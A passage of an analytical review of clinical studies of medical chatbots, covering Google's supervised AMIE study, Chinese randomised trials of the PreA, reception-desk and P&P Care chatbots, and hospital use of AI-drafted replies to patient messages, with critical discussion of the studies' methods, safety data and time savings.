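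Of the 14 patients who started a chat but didn't finish, seven had technical problems or departed from the study protocol, and five were cut off by system failures. The other two had concerns the study excluded, one about pregnancy and one about mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. These were only two of 114 patients, but their cases show that a service can't keep such patients away from an agent by checking only the booked reason for the visit.

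The two patients who missed their appointments were not harmed. One was outside Massachusetts on the day of a video visit, and state law did not allow the visit from out of state. The other had recovered.

Participants were older than Mo's patients but younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent care visits. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly or had long medication lists and complicated histories. The study offered participants $25 for the chat and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow. Participants were willing to try a medical chatbot on a computer, with a webcam call and a stranger watching, so the 88% completion rate is probably a poor guide to how many of the clinic's other patients would finish a chat.

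### A physician on every call

Seven board-certified internists took turns as supervisors. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervisor followed the chat with camera and microphone off. The supervisors had instructions to interrupt under any of four conditions:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the conversation with AMIE
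- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- an explicit request from the patient to end the session

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, addressing concerns, clarifying information and correcting any errors or hallucinations (statements made up by the model).

The study began with a pilot of ten patients, after which the team paused recruitment. Hospital staff read all the transcripts and other data to check that the supervision worked, and recruitment then resumed with no change to the protocol.

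The supervisors made no safety stops in the 100 completed chats, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. They may also have let less urgent problems pass without a stop, because the third criterion left a lot to individual judgement and they could deal with a problem in the debrief instead. For example, if AMIE had failed to ask the patient with the rash about breathing, the supervisor could have let the chat finish and asked a few minutes later. The patient would have been safe, and no stop would have been recorded. The number of corrections is therefore a better guide to AMIE's mistakes than the number of stops.

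The preprint describes three occasions when a supervisor stepped in with a remark, during the chat or at its end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

The published version reports more chats with problems than the preprint. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and clinical information had to be added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six". The hallucination may have occurred in one of the five chats that needed additions, so the figure to use instead of the preprint's three is five or six, or roughly one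 chat in twenty. The wrong surgery date is probably the hallucination, and the two remarks about emergencies are probably among the five additions. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, calls the additions frequent, which is an overstatement because only five chats needed them.

The remarks about emergencies matter more than the wrong date. Leaving open whether a patient has an emergency, or being unclear about when to seek emergency care, is arguably an error that could harm patients, although neither case triggered a stop and neither patient was harmed.

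After the chats, a clinician rated one conversation "somewhat harmful", and Hits Radio reports that AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and made the patient anxious. AMIE may have been right to list cancer, but showing patients a long list of possible diagnoses means that some will read about a frightening disease days before anyone can examine them.

The *Lancet* version concludes that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told the press that because a doctor supervised every chat and then spoke to the patient, the study can't show how safe the approach would be without such oversight.

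### How often the right diagnosis was on the list

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's chart, including later test results, scans and specialists' notes. They agreed on the most reasonable final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of the three then compared this diagnosis with AMIE's ranked list and counted a match if the list contained it or a very close diagnosis.

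AMIE had a match among its first seven candidates in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), among its first three in 73 (75%), and in first place in 55 (56%). With so few cases, the margins of error are wide, and the last figure could reasonably be anywhere from 46% to 66%.

The 90% figure has received the most attention, but a case counted as correct if any of seven suggested diagnoses was right or close. A clinician can still use such a list as a reminder of something to rule out, but a patient reading it at home sees at least six diagnoses that are probably wrong and has no examination to narrow them down.

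The final diagnosis was also less independent of AMIE than the eight-week wait suggests. In 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, often about a complaint that went away by itself. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, which made agreement more likely. The 46 cases with a confirming test are a stricter check, because AMIE's list could not affect the result of a scan or blood test. AMIE's accuracy was still high in those cases, and although it was somewhat lower than in the others, the difference was not statistically significant.

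The two physicians who scored the lists were leading members of the research team, and they knew whose lists they were scoring. One of them spent part of the study period as a visiting researcher at Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, funded the work. They scored separately before settling their disagreements, which helps, but outside scorers would have been better. The percentages also have no human baseline, because nobody scored the clinicians' first impressions against the final diagnosis in the same way.

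Brodeur and colleagues also examined the notes AMIE kept during the chats. In conversations that ended with a correct diagnosis, its list of possible diagnoses was already much better after the first exchange than in the other conversations, and it improved with further questions. In the others, more questions did not help. AMIE's stated confidence rose in both groups and was no higher when it was right. The team concludes that showing these notes to doctors would probably not improve their diagnoses. For the same reason, an agent like this could not safely use its own confidence to decide which patients need a doctor.

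### A different model after 50 chats

Halfway through the study, AMIE became slow because the research system was short of computing power. After 50 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. This solved the delays, and the researchers expected only a minimal loss of performance.

They may well be right, but the study was too small to reliably detect a moderate loss. With about 50 patients on each model, a ten-point gap in diagnostic accuracy could easily arise by chance. The headline results combine patients from both models, so they don't show how either performed alone. The ten-patient pilot and the safety pause covered only the first model, and Brodeur and colleagues don't describe a second pause after the change.

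### The blinded comparison with clinicians

Each patient saw one of the practice's primary care providers, who included senior physicians, doctors in training and nurse practitioners. Eight internists rated the diagnoses and management plans from both AMIE and the providers. Three of them rated each case, and the analysis used the median score. Some of the eight had also supervised chats, but none rated the case of a patient whose chat they had watched.

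The study team tried to hide which diagnoses and management plans came from AMIE and which came from the providers. They collected the providers' diagnoses and plans from the charts. AMIE usually listed more diagnoses, which could have identified it, so the team cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote both management plans in a common format with sections for tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers checked 270 rewritten outputs by hand to make sure that the meaning hadn't changed.

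The raters were also asked to guess the source of each output. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. The researchers take the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked, but that figure counts every case without a guess as a failure to identify the source. When raters did guess, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore often had some idea of the source, though far less than the evaluators in the earlier comparison, who recognised nearly every chatbot answer.

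| What the raters judged | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the diagnosis list | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Providers better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Providers better | 0.004 |

The first three rows do not prove that AMIE and the providers were equally good. A study of 98 cases can miss a real difference, and this one was not designed to demonstrate equivalence. The researchers also corrected for asking five questions, in effect multiplying each p-value by five, which makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely. If the 0.1 for appropriateness is the corrected value, as the description of the method implies, the uncorrected value is about 0.02, and AMIE and the providers may well have differed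 on appropriateness too.

The comparison favoured the providers. AMIE had only what the patient typed, while the providers could open the health record, examine the patient and hear how the patient sounded. They also received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses. In 57% of the surveys from providers who had read this material, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The raters were therefore comparing AMIE alone with clinicians who often had its help, and it is unknown how those clinicians would have done without it.

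Cutting the lists put AMIE at a disadvantage as well. If a provider had written down two diagnoses and AMIE had listed the right one third, the raters did not see it.

One feature of the comparison, however, may have favored AMIE. The providers wrote their notes for the chart during a working day and may have left out reasoning and options they had considered, while AMIE wrote its plan as a complete answer. Putting both in a common format made them look alike but could not restore anything the providers had left out.

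Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE scored lower on practicality and cost because it lacked information. Without an examination or a health record, it has to consider more diagnoses, and ruling them out takes more tests. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, giving AMIE access to health records should narrow the gap. But the model may tend to order too many tests regardless of the information it has, in which case access to records would help much less.

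### What patients thought of AMIE

Patients filled in their questionnaires after the debrief. As with Mo, the ratings therefore reflect a doctor's personal attention as well as the software.

Most patients rated AMIE well for politeness, listening, putting them at ease and explaining their condition, and most would be happy to use it again. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Negative ratings stayed below 10% on every item of that questionnaire, so most of the others were undecided. These patients had signed a consent form that explained the study and had a physician from their own hospital on the call, so people who use such an agent in an ordinary app might have stronger doubts. However, Mo's users trusted their service about as much as patients who talked only with doctors did.

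Clinicians who later read the transcripts gave AMIE higher ratings than the patients did for understanding the patients' concerns, addressing those concerns, showing empathy and looking after the patients' welfare. This difference is another reason to be cautious about the empathy ratings in the forum studies. The patients in Boston also gave lower ratings than the actors who had played patients in Google's earlier simulations.

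The faults the clinicians found were gaps in the history. They gave unfavourable ratings for family history in four cases, past illnesses in two and medicines in one.

Patients completed the same questionnaire on their attitudes towards AI in general before the chat, after it and after the appointment. Their scores improved after the chat (p < 0.001) and stayed at about the new level, with patients seeing more use in AI and having fewer concerns. AMIE can't be credited with all of this, because the patients had volunteered for a study of AI and, between the first two questionnaires, had also talked to a friendly physician who could clear up mistakes. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much each of these contributed.

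Observation could also have changed the results, because people tend to behave differently when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the ratings. They add that it probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online, which can lead a language model to give worse answers. Patients alone at home will do this, so the same software could have a worse safety record in an unobserved service.

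### What the clinicians did with the transcripts

The providers returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those 60, they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment, partly because staff had to process and email the files. In the other 44, providers found the material helpful for preparing in 33 and unhelpful in four, and they trusted the information in 64%.

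The researchers also interviewed the ten providers who had seen the most study patients. The providers compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and found them more detailed than the usual intake notes. They said patients arrived with their story in order, which left more time in the visit to check details and discuss what to do. Some providers objected that they received the material outside their normal preparation time, so they had to review the same patient twice. The supervising physicians worried that a clinician who had read AMIE's list might settle on its suggestions too early.

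Google's announcement of the *Lancet* paper put the relationship between patients and physicians in its headline. The preprint's evidence that AMIE affects this relationship comes mainly from these ten interviews and from 20 more with patients, some of whom spoke to the researchers before seeing their clinician. Their accounts are a good reason to test for this effect in a trial where some patients see their clinician without talking to AMIE first.

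## Randomised trials of patient chatbots in Chinese hospitals

In early 2025, researchers in China tested PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients in hospital waiting rooms and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Unlike the Boston study of AMIE, this trial included a group of patients who saw a clinician without talking to the chatbot first. An earlier Chinese trial had tested a chatbot in a simpler job, at a hospital reception desk.

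### The reception desk trial of 2024

Outpatients ask reception nurses where to find a department, which specialist to see or whether they may eat before a test. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, tested a chatbot to answer such questions at a hospital in Shenzhen. They randomly assigned adults to the chatbot or to a nurse and analysed 1,080 conversations with the chatbot and 1,084 with nurses. Patients spoke into a microphone and heard the chatbot's answers read aloud. A nurse reviewed and changed an answer only when an alert system flagged it, so the chatbot worked under far less supervision than Mo or AMIE.

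Patients gave the chatbot service an average satisfaction score of 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the nurses. Questions and answers had to be repeated in 3.2% of the chatbot group's conversations and 14.4% of the nurses'. Evaluators who did not know which group the answers came from found no significant difference in factual accuracy (4.18 for the chatbot group and 4.23 for the nurses) or safety (4.03 and 4.00). They rated the chatbot group's answers much higher for empathy, but brief courtesies could raise that score considerably. In one published example, a nurse told a patient that gastroenterology was in "Area B on the first floor" and scored 2 out of 5. The chatbot scored 4 for giving the same location, wishing the patient a nice day and offering more help.

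The chatbot's accuracy depended on local information that the researchers had extracted from recorded conversations at the hospitals. In tests before the trial, removing this information cut the accuracy score from 4.18 to 1.98. A hospital using such a system would therefore have to update the information whenever a clinic moved or changed its hours.

The alert system responded to signs of uncertainty, such as the phrase "I'm not sure". It caught 34 of the 40 replies that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. Such an alert does little to catch wrong answers that are stated confidently. In another published example, a parent reported that a coughing child was now wheezing and suddenly had difficulty breathing. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and promised to warn the staff there. The chatbot first directed them to paediatrics on the third floor and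 mentioned the emergency department only at the end. Evaluators gave the nurse's answer 5 for safety and the chatbot's answer 1.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) also raise a statistical problem in their review of 28 reports, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*. Twenty nurses in the trial took turns working in both groups, but the analysis apparently treated every conversation as independent. A few unusually curt or kind nurses could have affected hundreds of ratings, so the results are less certain than the published p-values suggest. The trial also did not follow patients to find out whether the advice had harmed anyone.

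### PreA's interview and report

Many Chinese patients go to a large hospital without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter. The chatbot PreA, short for pre-assessment, is meant to fill this gap. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it at two teaching hospitals in western China from February to April 2025, with 111 specialists in 24 disciplines.

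The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to three groups of nearly equal size. People in the first group used PreA on a phone on their own, those in the second used it with a medical assistant's help, and those in the third saw the specialist without using it. Sixty-nine people left or became ineligible, with similar numbers in each group, and the analysis included the other 2,069.

Participants had an average age of 48, and about a fifth were relatives or other carers taking part for a patient. About 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan, and 15% had no schooling beyond primary school. They were a much broader group than Mo's young users or the English-speaking volunteers in Boston. The trial excluded people with psychological disorders, so it provides no evidence on how such agents handle mental distress.

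PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Patients could type or speak. PreA asked about their symptoms and medical history, then suggested one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Conversations averaged 3.5 minutes and about nine turns, in line with the developers' target of eight to ten, which they chose because patients and staff wanted a short interview. This is probably enough for the patient with a rash on amoxicillin, but less suitable for people with several illnesses and a long list of medicines, who often needed long chats with AMIE.

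PreA then wrote a referral report covering the patient's complaints, personal and family history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. Just before the visit, the specialist spent an average of 15 seconds reading it on the patient's phone. The researchers used the phone so that doctors could not copy the text into their notes. For patients in the control group, the specialist received a report containing only age and sex.

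Before the trial, the team used 300 simulated patients to test whether further training on 515 recorded consultations from clinics and community health centres would improve PreA. The retrained version did much worse. Experts scored its diagnostic work at 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the version without this training. It offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases that needed one and suggested no tests in 39% of cases that needed them. It also reproduced the habits of hurried doctors, including an unfriendly tone. Recorded conversations can be a poor model of how to practise medicine but still a good source of local facts, such as the location of a laboratory, as they were in the reception trial.

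### Shorter visits and higher ratings

Tao and colleagues named three main outcomes: the length of the specialist visit, patients' ratings of how easy it was to communicate, and specialists' ratings of how much the report helped them. They called the last of these "care coordination". All the differences in the table were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
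| Length of specialist visit (minutes) | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patient satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Care coordination, rated by specialists (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Visits after PreA were 28.7% shorter (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 34.8%). In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) considers this the most robust of the three main results because the times came from the PreA platform and hospital records. But the specialists could tell from the report which patients had used PreA, and they influenced how long each visit lasted. If they expected these patients to need less time, they may have hurried them, and accurate timing would not remove that bias.

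Specialists also spent about 11 seconds longer reading a PreA report than a control report, which reduces the time saved from 1.3 minutes to roughly 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with PreA to shorten the visit by 1.3 minutes, which Basu describes as partly a transfer of work from doctors to patients. This may be little burden to patients if they would otherwise be sitting in a waiting room, but El Arab and colleagues note that the trial did not report the total time from arrival to the end of care.

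Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for colleagues outside the trial. The researchers matched the two groups by specialty, shift, seniority and other characteristics but did not assign doctors to them at random. Doctors who join a trial of a time-saving tool may already work faster, so the difference is weak evidence that PreA lets a hospital treat more patients.

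It is also unclear whether shorter visits are desirable here. Basu points out that 4.4 minutes was already brief, and that average consultations around the world range from under one minute to more than 22. If PreA collects the history well, the doctor can use the remaining time to examine and explain, but a shorter visit also leaves less time to find anything important that PreA missed. Patients rated the doctors as more attentive after using PreA, which makes it less likely that they felt rushed.

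Satisfaction was 0.58 points higher with PreA, compared with 0.16 points higher in the Mo trial. The ratings also covered all analysed participants. However, patients answered the questionnaire after seeing the specialist, so the scores, like those for Mo and AMIE, also reflect a doctor's attention.

Patients also knew which group they were in. Some had joined to try PreA and may have been disappointed if they were assigned to the control group. Basu suggests that novelty and extra attention could explain part of the gain. The difference is large enough that PreA probably improved the visits, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

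The reported improvement in the doctor's attentiveness was not significant among patients with higher incomes or those in paediatric departments. Basu treats this as an early warning about fairness. But only 131 participants attended paediatrics, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement there.

The rise in care coordination scores from 1.73 to 3.69 is the least surprising result, because specialists were comparing a report on symptoms, history and possible diagnoses with one that gave only the patient's age and sex. Basu observes that almost any structured report would score better than that. The minimal report was a fair picture of usual care at these hospitals, but a clinic whose patients already arrive with a proper referral letter should expect a much smaller benefit.

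Tao and colleagues report the change as a 113% increase, which Basu rightly criticises. The lowest possible score was 1, and if the scale had run from 0 to 4 instead, the same answers would have produced an increase of about 268%. The gain of roughly two points is more useful because it would be the same on either scale.

These results may depend on the setting, where clinics are crowded and visits are very short. *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), registered in May 2025, is another randomised trial that gives patients a language model before outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital.

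### Agreement with the specialists' notes

In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers checked the medical content of PreA's reports against the specialists' notes for 576 patients. The reports agreed with the notes on the history in 65.8% of cases, on the diagnosis in 66.7% and on which tests to order in 70.7%. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the category.

The low rate of disagreement is partly a result of missing notes. In roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the specialist had written nothing that the researchers could compare with PreA's report. Among the cases with notes, the disagreement rate was about 4% to 8%. Nobody knows whether PreA did equally well in the others. Doctors may leave a section blank because the case is simple or because they are too busy, and a busy doctor could easily miss a mistake.

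A case could also count as agreement if PreA included an accepted diagnosis among its suggestions, even if it did not put the specialist's diagnosis first. As with AMIE, the specialists had read the report before writing their notes, which may explain some of the agreement. Tao and colleagues had no later test results to check the diagnoses against, so their percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy.

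To check whether doctors were copying PreA's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. The program did little better than chance, which they call compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt PreA's output.

That conclusion is too strong, because the program could find a consistent difference across hundreds of notes but could not show what influenced a particular decision. If a specialist would have diagnosed acid reflux but accepted PreA's suggestion of gastritis, the note would look like any other note about gastritis. The doctors' feedback suggests that PreA did influence some decisions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found it useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

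Experts also rated PreA's reports far higher than the doctors' notes, with scores of 4.49 and 2.49 out of 5 for diagnosis. The notes are a poor human baseline because some were blank and a busy doctor's note serves a different purpose from a full referral report. The raters also came from the panel whose low scores had led the team to revise PreA during its development, so its reports were already adapted to that panel's idea of a good report.

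### What the trial recorded on safety

Tao and colleagues did not include safety among the trial's outcomes, and their article gives no count of adverse events, potentially harmful errors or emergencies that PreA failed to recognise. El Arab and colleagues also found no outcome for diagnostic safety or patients' later health. Without such data, the trial does not show that PreA caused no harm. Doctors in the Mo and AMIE studies at least recorded problems in the conversations.

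The trial could record a success for PreA even if PreA left out an important question and a specialist noticed and asked it in time to prevent harm, because the visit could still be short and the patient could rate it highly.

Basu recommends that future trials measure how often the chatbot omits an important finding, invents one or steers the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis. Doctors could record much of this by marking corrections to the report during each visit. Researchers could also follow up patients after a few weeks to check for missed diagnoses.

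### The claim that PreA can operate autonomously

Tao and colleagues conclude that similar results in the two PreA groups "confirmed the autonomous operation capability" of the chatbot. In the second group, a medical assistant guided patients through the conversation and offered technical support for the chatbot's interface, which resembled WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The article does not describe the assistant checking PreA's medical questions or correcting its diagnoses, so the comparison tested whether patients could use the chatbot without help.

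There is good evidence that helping patients use PreA makes little difference to the length of their visits. Visits averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used PreA alone and 3.17 minutes when they had help. El Arab and colleagues correctly object that researchers must define in advance how large a difference they will accept before they can claim equivalence. Still, the published averages and spreads suggest that the true difference is probably less than 20 seconds either way. Results were also similar across levels of education and income. A hospital could reasonably decide not to provide a helper for every patient, but it should keep someone available for people who struggle with a phone.

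The trial cannot show what would happen if patients went home with only PreA's advice, because a specialist saw every patient after the chatbot conversation. The specialists made the final diagnoses, ordered the tests and chose the treatment.

Similar visit times and ratings also do not show that the two groups were equally safe. If PreA had missed an emergency in 1% of conversations with an assistant present and 2% without one, groups of about 690 would have had around seven and fourteen missed emergencies, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Even if the researchers had counted these errors, they could have failed to detect a doubling of the risk. Equal rates could also have been too high for a service without doctors.

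Basu accepts that PreA can run without staff to help patients use it, but recommends that hospitals start with it as an aid under clinicians' supervision. That is the sensible reading of the trial, because the finding about technical help does not justify removing medical supervision. The distinction matters to buyers, since Basu reports that PreA's developers are discussing licences and intend to develop it as a regulated medical device. Tencent's WeChat AI division provided computing resources and technical support.

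### The companion trial in primary care

A partly overlapping team tested a related chatbot, P&P Care, which also ran on GPT-4o mini, outside hospitals. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,113 residents of towns and villages in 11 Chinese provinces in March 2025. Participants discussed their own recent or current illnesses, and the researchers used simulated patients only while developing the system. However, local teams had approached the participants for the study, and some may have been more curious about the chatbot than in need of care.

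Everyone in the trial used P&P Care. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to first watch short lessons on how to start a conversation, manage the time and end the session. Evaluators then read the transcripts and scored how well participants understood their health needs. Those who had received the lessons scored 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.34 for the others (p < 0.001). Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial gives good evidence that a little preparation improves the conversation, and such preparation may help users who leave out important information, a problem Bean and colleagues found. The trial did not include a randomised comparison of the chatbot with doctors.

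For comparison, the researchers collected 110 conversations from ordinary clinics and 110 from a telemedicine website. Physicians scored P&P Care's diagnostic work at 4.13 out of 5 when participants had taken the lessons, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. However, the groups consisted of different patients with different complaints. Clinic doctors had also examined the patient in 39% of the recorded visits, and transcripts capture little of what they learned from listening to the chest or measuring blood pressure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultations were easy to recognise from their informal talk. The scores suggest that P&P Care asks more complete questions than these doctors did, but they are weak evidence that its diagnoses are more often right.

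Li and colleagues also report that the chatbot's responses showed "100% safety compliance" and contained no hallucinations. The system's design explains much of this result. One program screened each response for unsafe content, and another checked it for signs of invented facts, before a participant saw it. If a response failed, the chatbot tried again up to three times and then used a fallback. Every response that reached a participant should therefore have passed the automated checks.

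Neither check can guarantee correct medical advice. The first, Llama Guard, is a general filter for harmful content. The second, SelfCheckGPT, looks for contradictions between several answers from a model, so a model that repeats the same mistake each time can pass. Li and colleagues say that people also evaluated the responses, but they do not explain what those reviewers counted as unsafe or how they checked more than 21,000 conversational turns. The physicians' average score of 4.13 for diagnosis also does not rule out mistakes. The researchers did not follow up with participants to learn whether anyone had acted on bad advice or delayed seeing a doctor.

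## AI-drafted replies that staff check before sending

In the P&P Care trial, automated filters checked the chatbot's answers before participants saw them. At several large American health systems and a Dutch university hospital, staff instead check a model's draft replies before sending them. The model handles one message at a time and never messages the patient directly, so it is a simpler tool than Mo or AMIE.

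Hospitals hope that drafts will save staff time, but they also rely on them to catch the model's mistakes. These aims conflict to some extent, because careful checking reduces the time saved.

### From message to draft

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or old messages. It reports that the live tests have mostly used software from Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, often with OpenAI's GPT-4.

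*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the drafting process at UW Health in Wisconsin. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar one at University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands. The software first sorts incoming messages into general questions, test results, medicines or paperwork. It then collects information from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, current medicines and upcoming appointments. UW Health also includes the most recent clinical note.

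Each class has its own prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the message and the chart data. UW Health's candidate prompts told GPT-4 to act as a helpful, respectful and honest primary care provider, open with a formal greeting, use relevant details from the record and follow a few sample replies. The clinician sees the draft next to the patient's message and either edits the draft or starts with a blank page. In Groningen, the software required clinicians to review a draft before sending it.

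For the patient who developed a rash on amoxicillin, the software would probably choose the prompt for medicines and supply the allergy list, which could show an earlier reaction to penicillin that the patient never mentioned. But the chart can't show whether the patient is having trouble breathing now.

The draft depends heavily on which chart data the model receives. At a clinic in Colorado, a patient wrote about "knuckle swallow in the morning", and the model correctly interpreted "swallow" as "swelling" because the last note mentioned rheumatoid arthritis. When another patient wrote about yellowish nasal discharge, the model had no information about the clinic's specialty and suggested ruling out a leak of the fluid around the brain. That might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant at this one.

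### Early use in Colorado and Groningen

Nine UCHealth clinics tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patient messages from September 2023 to March 2024. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. In a survey, nurses liked the tool much more than their colleagues did.

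| Share who agreed | Nurses (12) | Medical assistants (14) | Physicians and other clinicians (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can reply more quickly | 92% | 50% | 46% |
| It is easier to express empathy | 92% | 43% | 42% |
| Minimal risk of giving incorrect information | 67% | 14% | 28% |

Only 12% of the physicians and other clinicians agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits. English and colleagues suggest that physicians receive more complex messages, which are harder for a model to answer. That is plausible, but the survey included only 12 nurses, so a few different answers would have changed the nurses' percentages a lot.

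The Groningen test ran from March to June 2024 and covered 919 replies sent by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report an adoption rate of 58%, far above Colorado's, but they counted every reply in which the clinician opened the draft as a starting point. In more than half of these replies, the final message had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Clinicians kept more of the draft in 227 replies, about 25% of the total.

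One published example shows why a clinician might discard a draft and write a new reply. A patient with norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting three weeks. The clinician recommended four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high and expressed sympathy about the illness.

Better prompts do not necessarily lead staff to use more drafts. At UW Health, 27 physicians used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts over eight months. Halfway through, the team introduced an optimised prompt, and the share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. Use did not rise, and after statistical adjustment it fell slightly. Afshar and colleagues suspect that the physicians had already formed firm opinions of the tool. Use rose to 35.8% when 17 nurses joined and staff received more training, but these changes came together, so their separate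 effects are unknown.

### Whether replies became faster

Reports often disagree about whether draft replies save time, partly because some measure handling time and others measure turnaround time. Handling time is how long a clinician spends reading and answering a message. Turnaround time is how long the patient waits for the answer, and the message sits in the inbox for most of that wait. A draft could shorten the wait without saving any working time, by making a clinician more willing to answer immediately.

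Two American studies measured handling time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared a five-week pilot at Stanford with the period before it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego. Of these, 25 received the tool immediately, 27 later and 70 were controls, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

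The evidence on turnaround time comes from two health systems in New York City. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analyses the work of 75 health professionals at NYU Langone from October 2023 to August 2024. Oded Nov's team observed more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. A study published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 covers 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Columbia introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study's results.

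| Health system | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Handling time | No change |
| UC San Diego | Handling time | Longer reading, no change in replying, longer replies |
| Groningen | Handling time | 153 seconds with the draft, 157 without (no significant difference) |
| NYU Langone | Turnaround time | 6.8% shorter with drafts |
| Columbia | Turnaround time | 8.6% longer after the introduction of drafts, 29.5% shorter when clinicians used one |

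The Groningen data explain why drafts saved so little working time. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of a draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started with a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34, so clinicians may have given patients fuller answers for the same amount of work.

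The two Columbia figures come from the same study but were reported under opposite headlines. Yesil's headline in October said that AI replies do not always save time, while *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026), published in November, emphasised the gain. The 8.6% increase covers all replies after clinicians got access to the tool, including those written without a draft, whereas the 29.5% reduction covers only replies for which clinicians chose to use a draft.

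Clinicians choose when to use a draft, which makes the reduction in response time hard to interpret. Suppose they answer simple questions within two hours and difficult ones within twenty, with or without AI. If they use drafts mainly for the simple questions, replies with drafts will be much faster on average even though the tool has saved no time. Researchers can adjust for differences that the health record captures, such as the type of message, but they can't easily adjust for a clinician's judgement that a draft is good enough to use.

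Yesil writes that making the system available "led to longer delays", but the study was observational and could not establish that the system caused the overall increase. Message volume, staffing or the season may have changed after December 2024. Unused drafts could plausibly slow people down, though. At NYU Langone, the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, many of which probably needed no reply. According to TechTarget, the researchers estimated that reading a message and its draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

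A hospital considering the tool should give more weight to the overall figure than to the result for replies with drafts, because it will pay for the whole rollout. On present evidence, it should not expect the tool to reliably reduce working time or waiting time.

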